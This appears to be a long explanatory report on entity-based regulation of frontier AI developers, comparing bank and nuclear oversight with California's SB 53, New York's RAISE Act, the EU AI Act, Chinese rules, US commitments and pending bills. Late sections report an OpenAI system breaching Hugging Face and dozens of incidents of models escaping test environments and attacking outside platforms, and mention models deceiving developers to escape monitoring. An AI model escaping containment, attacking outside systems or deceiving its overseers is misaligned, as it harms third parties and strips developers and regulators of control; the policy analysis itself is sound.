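# Entity-based oversight in other sectors and how it could work alongside technical standards for AI

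## What entity-based oversight is and why it is proposed for AI

Entity-based oversight is regulation that places legal duties on an organisation because of what it is or does as a whole. These duties cover its management, security and internal procedures as well as what it sells. Banks, insurers, airlines and operators of nuclear power plants work under rules of this kind. Some researchers and former officials now want the same for frontier developers, the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

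A government might have reason to regulate a bank as a whole but a drug maker mainly through its products. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. For example, the terms of a savings account can stay the same while the bank loses control of its lending. A medicine that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws this contrast and places AI developers with the banks. US law makes roughly the same distinction, applying drug rules primarily to each drug but basing many rules for financial institutions on traits of the institution, such as its size.

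### Where a rule can attach

Every regulatory law needs a trigger, the test that decides whether the law covers a company or product. Under model-based regulation, the trigger is a property of an AI model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. It is usually the computing power used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10^26.

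Use-based regulation instead governs what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. Many people who doubt the need for new AI law prefer this approach. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, favors applying existing laws to AI applications within each industry by default.

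A law can combine a model-based trigger with entity-based duties. For example, it could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate that developer's whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

Finance had a similar dispute after the 2008 crisis, when governments wanted to control the risks that large non-bank financial firms posed to the whole system. They could single out particular firms for stricter oversight, or regulate risky activities no matter who carried them out. Opinion later moved towards regulating activities. *Activities Are Not Enough!* responds to that shift by arguing that, without oversight of designated firms, the system stays open to the same risks as in 2008. *Escaping Entity-Centrism in Financial Services Regulation* makes the opposite criticism, that rules which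 stop at the legal boundary of one firm miss several firms working together as a common enterprise. This criticism is relevant to AI too, since a developer may train its models in another company's data centres and sell them through a third company.

### Licences, supervision, audits and standards

Deciding which organisations to regulate does not settle how to regulate them. A licence is permission that an organisation needs before it can carry out an activity, and the authority can restrict or withdraw it. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials, who can demand information and press a firm to change before anyone has proved a breach. An audit is a periodic examination by an outside party against stated criteria. An ordinary bank is subject to all three. It needs a licence to open, supervisors watch it for as long as it operates, and an accounting firm audits its books each year.

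Supervision is the least familiar of these outside finance. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to bank oversight and defines it by the powers to gather information and to act on it with discretion. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, look at a new product before it reaches the market and ask for changes. Wills would extend this to AI through a law that bars developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision. So even this proposal to oversee companies may use a property of a model to decide which companies to oversee.

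A technical standard is a written specification for how to build, test or manage something, usually negotiated in a standards body. It has no legal force unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A product standard sets properties or tests for a product, such as the force a seat belt must withstand or a method for measuring how much an AI model will help someone write malicious code. A management-system standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, such as who answers for a given risk and how often senior managers review it. ISO 27001 is a management-system standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for AI. A firm can conform to either and still make a bad product, because these standards cover the firm's processes.

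Management-system standards suit entity-based oversight because they already apply to organisations. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, judged that existing security standards, including the management-system standard ISO 27001, were highly applicable to protecting AI models from theft. But there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and they thought it premature to write any into law.

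### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment added the condition that the computing cost at least $100 million. The compute threshold was a rough proxy for "the generation after GPT-4", and no research had shown that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that this one is becoming less closely connected to what it represents.

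Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, to train it to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more computing power to answer, but a threshold on training compute doesn't count that use. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

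Counting the compute has also become harder. When thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that about 99 percent of training compute went into the initial phase, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 industry observers put the later phases at 10 to 20 percent. It is also unclear whether to count compute spent on generating artificial training data, or whether to count the repeated part twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved point. Another open question is whether a new model trained below the threshold should be covered if it uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, so different states could choose different ones, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to favour the answer that keeps it below.

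Compute thresholds still have advantages. Toner and Fist noted that, for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They also expected evasion, and compared it with bank customers splitting up payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. But they worry that it will also cover a growing number of models well behind the frontier, and that a government with few AI experts will spread them across too many models. Defining coverage by a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, would not help either, because a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for it.

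Model-based rules typically require tests or disclosures when a developer releases a new model, but developers often make one by adjusting or combining existing models, or by changing the scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. A rule that covered every small change would be unworkable, while limiting it to large changes would require someone to define in advance which technical changes are large, and nobody knows which ones matter for safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that a covered developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. The developer would also report between those intervals when it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. Whether that decision resulted in a "new model" would have no legal significance.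 They acknowledge that detecting and measuring capabilities would still be difficult.

The last part of the argument is that some risks do not lie in any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as a training method, and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety. A developer might quietly abolish an internal committee that was meant to prevent both. Or it might use a model internally, perhaps to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and other software around the model. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no knowledge of dangerous biology, and another that is much weaker but has that knowledge.

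These cases are hypothetical, and the paper does not estimate their probability. They do show a gap that better thresholds cannot close, because a rule about the properties of models does not cover a careless hiring process. But this argument concerns what the duties should cover, so it would also hold under a law that used training compute to select the companies. A reader can accept it while rejecting all of the paper's claims about compute.

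They also give two reasons against use-based rules. First, a model's tendency to deceive would arise in training, and the businesses that use the model could hardly detect it. Second, use-based rules can apply to a very wide range of companies. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would be "deciding" who saw the advertisement.

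Defenders of model-based rules share part of this reasoning. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a newsletter post by oliritchie, points out that a regulator can ask the frontier companies once to make their models resist tampering, or ask thousands of intermediaries who lack the means to do it. Cars are subject both to rules on how people drive them and to rules on parts such as seat belts. This is a good argument for putting duties on developers, but it leaves open whether those duties should extend beyond the model.

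Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse any particular duties. Their framework could include anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and they say they might disagree with each other about the details. They still see a role for model-based and use-based rules, and their proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. They would prefer a trigger based on a company's spending, but concede that it could cover too few firms if dangerous capabilities spread. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws closer to disclosure than to constant inspection, built around transparency, incident reporting and published safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

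Ball returned to the subject in an essay in June 2026, after the US government had set up a testing programme for frontier models that it called voluntary. According to the summary in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball argued that the programme had become compulsory, model-by-model approval and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. Ball again proposed regulating the companies instead. Ball was about to join OpenAI, one of those companies, though the essay presents the views as personal.

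### Choosing precedents

Anyone who wants to learn from other sectors has to decide which ones, and for some years researchers mostly followed their intuition. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to do it systematically. Working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they scored US federal agencies on five variables:

- how restrictive an agency's rules are, from a count of restricting terms in the federal rulebook
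- expertise, as the share of staff with a doctorate
- enforcement against powerful companies, from fines on members of the S&P 500
- how often the rules call for risk assessment
- how often they call for an assessment of uncertainty

They wanted a sixth, attention to rare but catastrophic events, and dropped it because they could not get valid results.

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with almost twice the combined score of the Federal Reserve, which ranked second. Several other financial regulators followed closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the FAA's small office for commercial space launches were also in the top five percent.

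The list is meant as a set of candidates for study, not as a ranking. That caution is justified because counting words favors agencies with long rulebooks, whether or not the rules work. The search also did not distinguish between regulating companies and regulating products, so the Food and Drug Administration scores well although its drug rules start from the individual drug. People worried about AI catastrophes would probably care most about the missing sixth variable.

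A precedent can be useful even where the sectors differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The two differ greatly, since software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the development of AI, and governments do not agree on the risks. Hatz finds that many authors use the comparison for purposes that do not require a close likeness, such as finding vocabulary to describe rivalry between states or warning about what failed. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Copying an institution requires a closer likeness, and four questions help to judge whether it is close enough.

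AI is closer to finance than to drug development in how quickly its products change. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, so regulators have time to examine each drug. Financial products change quickly, and AI models change even faster.

Close supervision is expensive, so it is more practical when there are few firms to supervise. The United States has fewer than sixty nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve has reserved its most intensive supervision for about eight banking groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten US companies at the AI frontier in 2025, which is a manageable number as long as the frontier stays that small.

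Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, but there is no comparable estimate for AI.

If a firm's failures harm only its customers, contracts and lawsuits may provide much of the protection they need. But a bank collapse or a reactor accident harms people who never dealt with the firm, as would a large cyberattack carried out with an AI system.

The analogy with nuclear power and aviation is weakest on the question of failures. Regulators learned what to inspect in reactors and aircraft from decades of accidents, near misses and worn-out parts. Frontier AI has no such record, and its most feared failures have not happened, so regulators would have little basis for writing a nuclear-style inspection checklist for AI companies.

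Supporters usually reply by pointing to finance. Wills argues that supervision suits industries where regulators face uncertainty, since officials can learn as they go and tighten their demands later. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points to what financial regulators did after 2008, when they required buffers against losses and ran stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a hypothetical shock. Regulators can run these tests without knowing which shock will come. The reply has merit, but failures in finance are better understood than failures in AI. Banks have collapsed many times, and their losses are in money, which is easy to count. Even so, supervisors working inside the large banks before 2008 missed the danger building up between them because they looked at each bank separately. Finance shows that a government can oversee firms without settled knowledge of how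 they fail, though it will sometimes miss the failure.

One way to proceed under that limit is to begin with broad duties. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that the law first set a general requirement, such as keeping risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level, while regulators and independent outsiders closely watch how each developer tries to meet it. Detailed rules can follow once people know what they should contain. Until then, much depends on how well officials can judge whether a risk is acceptable without detailed rules, and the paper urges governments to start building that expertise urgently.

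## What AI developers are already required to do

At the end of 2026, any new entity-based oversight of frontier developers would add to existing law. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes aimed at these companies, and the EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. China requires companies to file most generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, although members of Congress have drafted bills that would go much further.

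### The state laws

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose enough for the government to check those practices.

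The main duties fall on large developers, which the law identifies by training compute and annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the framework, the developer must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model), and makes sure its staff follow the framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments.

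Some of the duties are entity-based in the full sense, since they apply even in a year when the company releases nothing. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell its officers and directors about those reports at least once a quarter.

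The law forbids retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, but it covers only the few whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill.

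The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The final act omits this ban. It also does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, and it sets lower fines than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

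New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and went further than California in creating a regulator. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees the state's banks and insurers, will administer the act. Large developers will file a disclosure statement with the state and pay assessments that fund the oversight. The act also lets the office make rules, so it could add detail without waiting for the legislature.

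Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. Like the other two laws, it requires developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. KPMG (2026) notes that it also adds its own requirements, and suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice if more states copy them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on published safety frameworks.

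### The European Union

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and inform businesses that build on the model, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, the provider must also test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must then assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

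Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is optional. Its chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a safety framework, much as in California, but it must also define in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It may not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It must also name who is responsible for managing systemic risks at each level of the organisation and give those people enough money and staff.

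Most leading US developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that doesn't sign is still subject to the EU AI Act and must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and tell a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

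| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and on risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; file a disclosure statement | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect models against attack |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
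| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None, but the company must disclose its use of outside evaluators | None | No audit of the company; the Code calls for independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |
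| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a fine of 3 percent would be more than $10 billion.

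The EU rules are less entity-based than the California law in one respect. They depend on a model reaching the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. California's internal-use summaries cover that case.

### China

China's rules depend on the service a company offers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, interprets this condition broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept their filing before they launch.

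The assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, under a 2024 technical document that the authorities later turned into a national standard. At least 90 percent of a sample of the service's answers must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse. The document lists 31 risks, most of which concern what the service tells users, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or violations of other people's rights.

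A company with two different services may therefore need two filings, while a company that builds on another's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration. The Measures require no filing for research or internal use as long as the public has no access. The filing requirement thus excludes much of what worries advocates of entity-based oversight, such as a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use.

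Some of the Chinese duties apply to the provider itself. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require a company to have internal systems for reviewing its algorithms, protecting data and responding to emergencies, and enough specialised staff to run them. The Measures also make the provider legally responsible for content as if it had produced it. But a provider's contact with the regulator usually begins with a particular service.

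### Washington's voluntary commitments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these measures authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, contrasts this with the "top-down regulatory approach" of the previous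 administration. The administration nevertheless restricted particular releases that month.

The order is about models and contains little about how the companies that make them are managed. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made commitments about their management by signing a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give the staff who oversee this enough authority, undergo independent audits, and have a board-level committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

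A federal task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force has since tried to set deadlines for the promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In early December it agreed dates with the six companies. The list now names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

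As written, these commitments resemble bank oversight more than anything in the state laws does, because they concern boards, internal controls and auditors. But a company can abandon them without breaking a law, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Reactions to the voluntary approach have been mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a route to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the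 agreement "a start".

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In June 2026, in the same week as Trump's order, a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The proposals now under discussion are much stricter on developers and would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

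Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime, though the approval would cover each model separately, whereas a bank's licence covers the institution.

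The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and it is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor (Maloy). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

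The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a rule governs how a company works, so testing a finished model could not replace it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

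It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the Joint Commitment, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said at about the same time that consensus was "elusive". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help the bills there, but the president could still veto them.

### The first year in California

There is little evidence yet on whether the state laws work. New York's act is not in force, and California's took effect less than a year ago. Much of the evidence California collects is also confidential. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The legislature and the governor receive the information, sometimes with parts removed. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

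The two fullest assessments so far both support starting with disclosure. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right first step because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. A government that acts too soon may lock in bad policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm, so it makes sense to begin by collecting evidence. But the guide also concludes that California must strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. Several of its many authors have since moved to the California government or to AI companies.

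In 2026 an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Duball, citing the *New York Times*, reports that staff concerns about model cybersecurity had gone unheeded months before and that executives had pressed for faster testing. This looks like the kind of management failure that entity-based oversight should catch. Yet SB 53, as enacted, might not count a break-in at another company as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. The definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

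California's government has already decided that its current law is not enough. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as a response to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. They call for the state to set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would still have to act on them.

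### Whether any law requires adequate safety

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. A developer has to publish a framework and follow it, but the framework can be weak. ARI adds that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this.

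According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about its risks. But a company that finds a commitment inconvenient can usually publish a weaker one, give its reasons and comply with that instead. Breaches may also go unnoticed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

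New York's amended act is similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Such a finding explains why the legislature acted but does not require developers to take that care. The ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks would have required it, but lawmakers removed the ban.

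The EU rules are the main exception to ARI's claim. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate those risks and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A provider that published a weak framework and followed it fully could still be in breach. The Commission can judge the substance of the framework, and its fines are large enough to matter to any developer.

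However, the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Under the Code, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, so the developer is still the first to judge what is adequate. The Commission does not approve models before release. It has to find weaknesses itself, often in documents the company wrote, and it has had the power to act on them only since August 2026. Developers in Europe already have a legal duty of adequacy, but what counts as adequate will depend on what the AI Office is willing to reject.

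## Deciding which companies are covered

Before regulating AI developers, lawmakers have to decide which ones the law will cover. Bank regulators have used both a detailed score and simple size thresholds, while the EU counts the users of online platforms. Proposals for AI borrow from all three methods and share some of their weaknesses.

### Scoring the largest banks

The most elaborate test identifies global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the method in *Global systemically important banks*. Each bank receives a score based on how much harm its failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is. The score covers the whole banking group, including its subsidiaries.

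Each year the 75 or so largest banks, plus a few that supervisors add, report 13 figures. For each figure, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points. It averages the points within each of five categories, giving two of the figures half the usual weight, and then averages the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list.

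ING, a large Dutch bank, is a useful example because it is close to the line. At the end of 2024 it had total exposures of €1,135 billion, according to ING's *Global systemically important banks indicators* (2025). The total for the sample was €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, so ING's score for size was 1,135 ÷ 112,282 × 10,000, or 101. The same calculation for the other categories gives these results:

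| Category | What the figures cover | ING's points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 101 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 379 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and debts with other financial firms; securities issued | 118 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting, trading | 34 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading | 102 |
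| **Average** | | **147** |

A bank that scores from 130 to 229 is placed in the lowest of five buckets and must hold extra shareholders' capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The surcharge rises to 3.5 percent in the top bucket. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the 2026 list has 29 banks. Sixteen are in the lowest bucket, the top bucket is empty, and JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, with a surcharge of 2.5 percent.

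ING made the list because of its foreign business. On size alone, it would have scored 101 and stayed off. A single measure of AI developers, such as spending, could similarly miss a company that spends little but whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products.

Because the score is based on shares, it also adjusts to growth in the industry without regulators having to amend the rule. A bank needed exposures of about €860 billion to score 130 on size in 2013, and about €1,460 billion in 2024. A test for AI could likewise use each developer's share of the industry's spending on computing power, although regulators would need figures from every sizeable developer to calculate it. The drawback is that a relative score stays the same if every firm becomes more dangerous at once.

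Toner and Fist faced the same choice when they tried to define "frontier AI". The term can mean the most advanced models at a given time, which change constantly, or all models above a fixed level of risk, which keep growing in number. They thought the first definition was more workable, mainly because so much about the newest models is uncertain. But a law based on it would stop covering older models even if they were still dangerous.

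Banks can also lower their scores by shrinking their balance sheets just before the year-end count. Because some were doing this, the Committee proposed in 2024 to use averages over the year instead. Supervisors may add a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects such cases to be rare and wants documented evidence for each.

### Size tiers for US banks

US rules rely more on fixed dollar amounts. A bank faces tougher requirements once it has $100 billion in assets, and still more at $250 billion and $700 billion. Because these thresholds are fixed, inflation and ordinary growth push banks over them even when the banks are no riskier.

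Medium-sized banks have also put off mergers that would take them over an asset threshold. Crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost a bank tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an account of a Reuters report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years.

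The Federal Reserve wants to raise some of the thresholds. Reuters reported that the highest might rise to about $960 billion, and the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion for some requirements, in line with economic growth. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has since confirmed that a revision is planned. The Fed is also considering adjusting the thresholds automatically every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Critics of bank mergers fear that higher thresholds would encourage more mergers, reducing competition and increasing systemic risk.

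### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the best-known case of a bank that grew too large for the rules it was under. It mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. In 2017 its parent company passed $50 billion in assets, the threshold for stricter federal standards under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 rules sorted large banks into four categories and put most banks of that size in the category with the lightest requirements. Banks in that category took the Fed's stress test every two years instead of every year and no longer had to run their own. Those that did not rely heavily on short-term market funding were also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires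 a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, about $115 billion a year later and $211 billion at the end of 2021. It passed $100 billion in late 2020, but the rules used a four-quarter average, so it entered the lightest category of large-bank regulation only in 2021. Transition periods then postponed its first Fed stress test until 2024. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then declared a risk to the whole financial system so that it could protect every depositor, although the parent had never reached $250 billion, the threshold for the rules aimed at the biggest banks.

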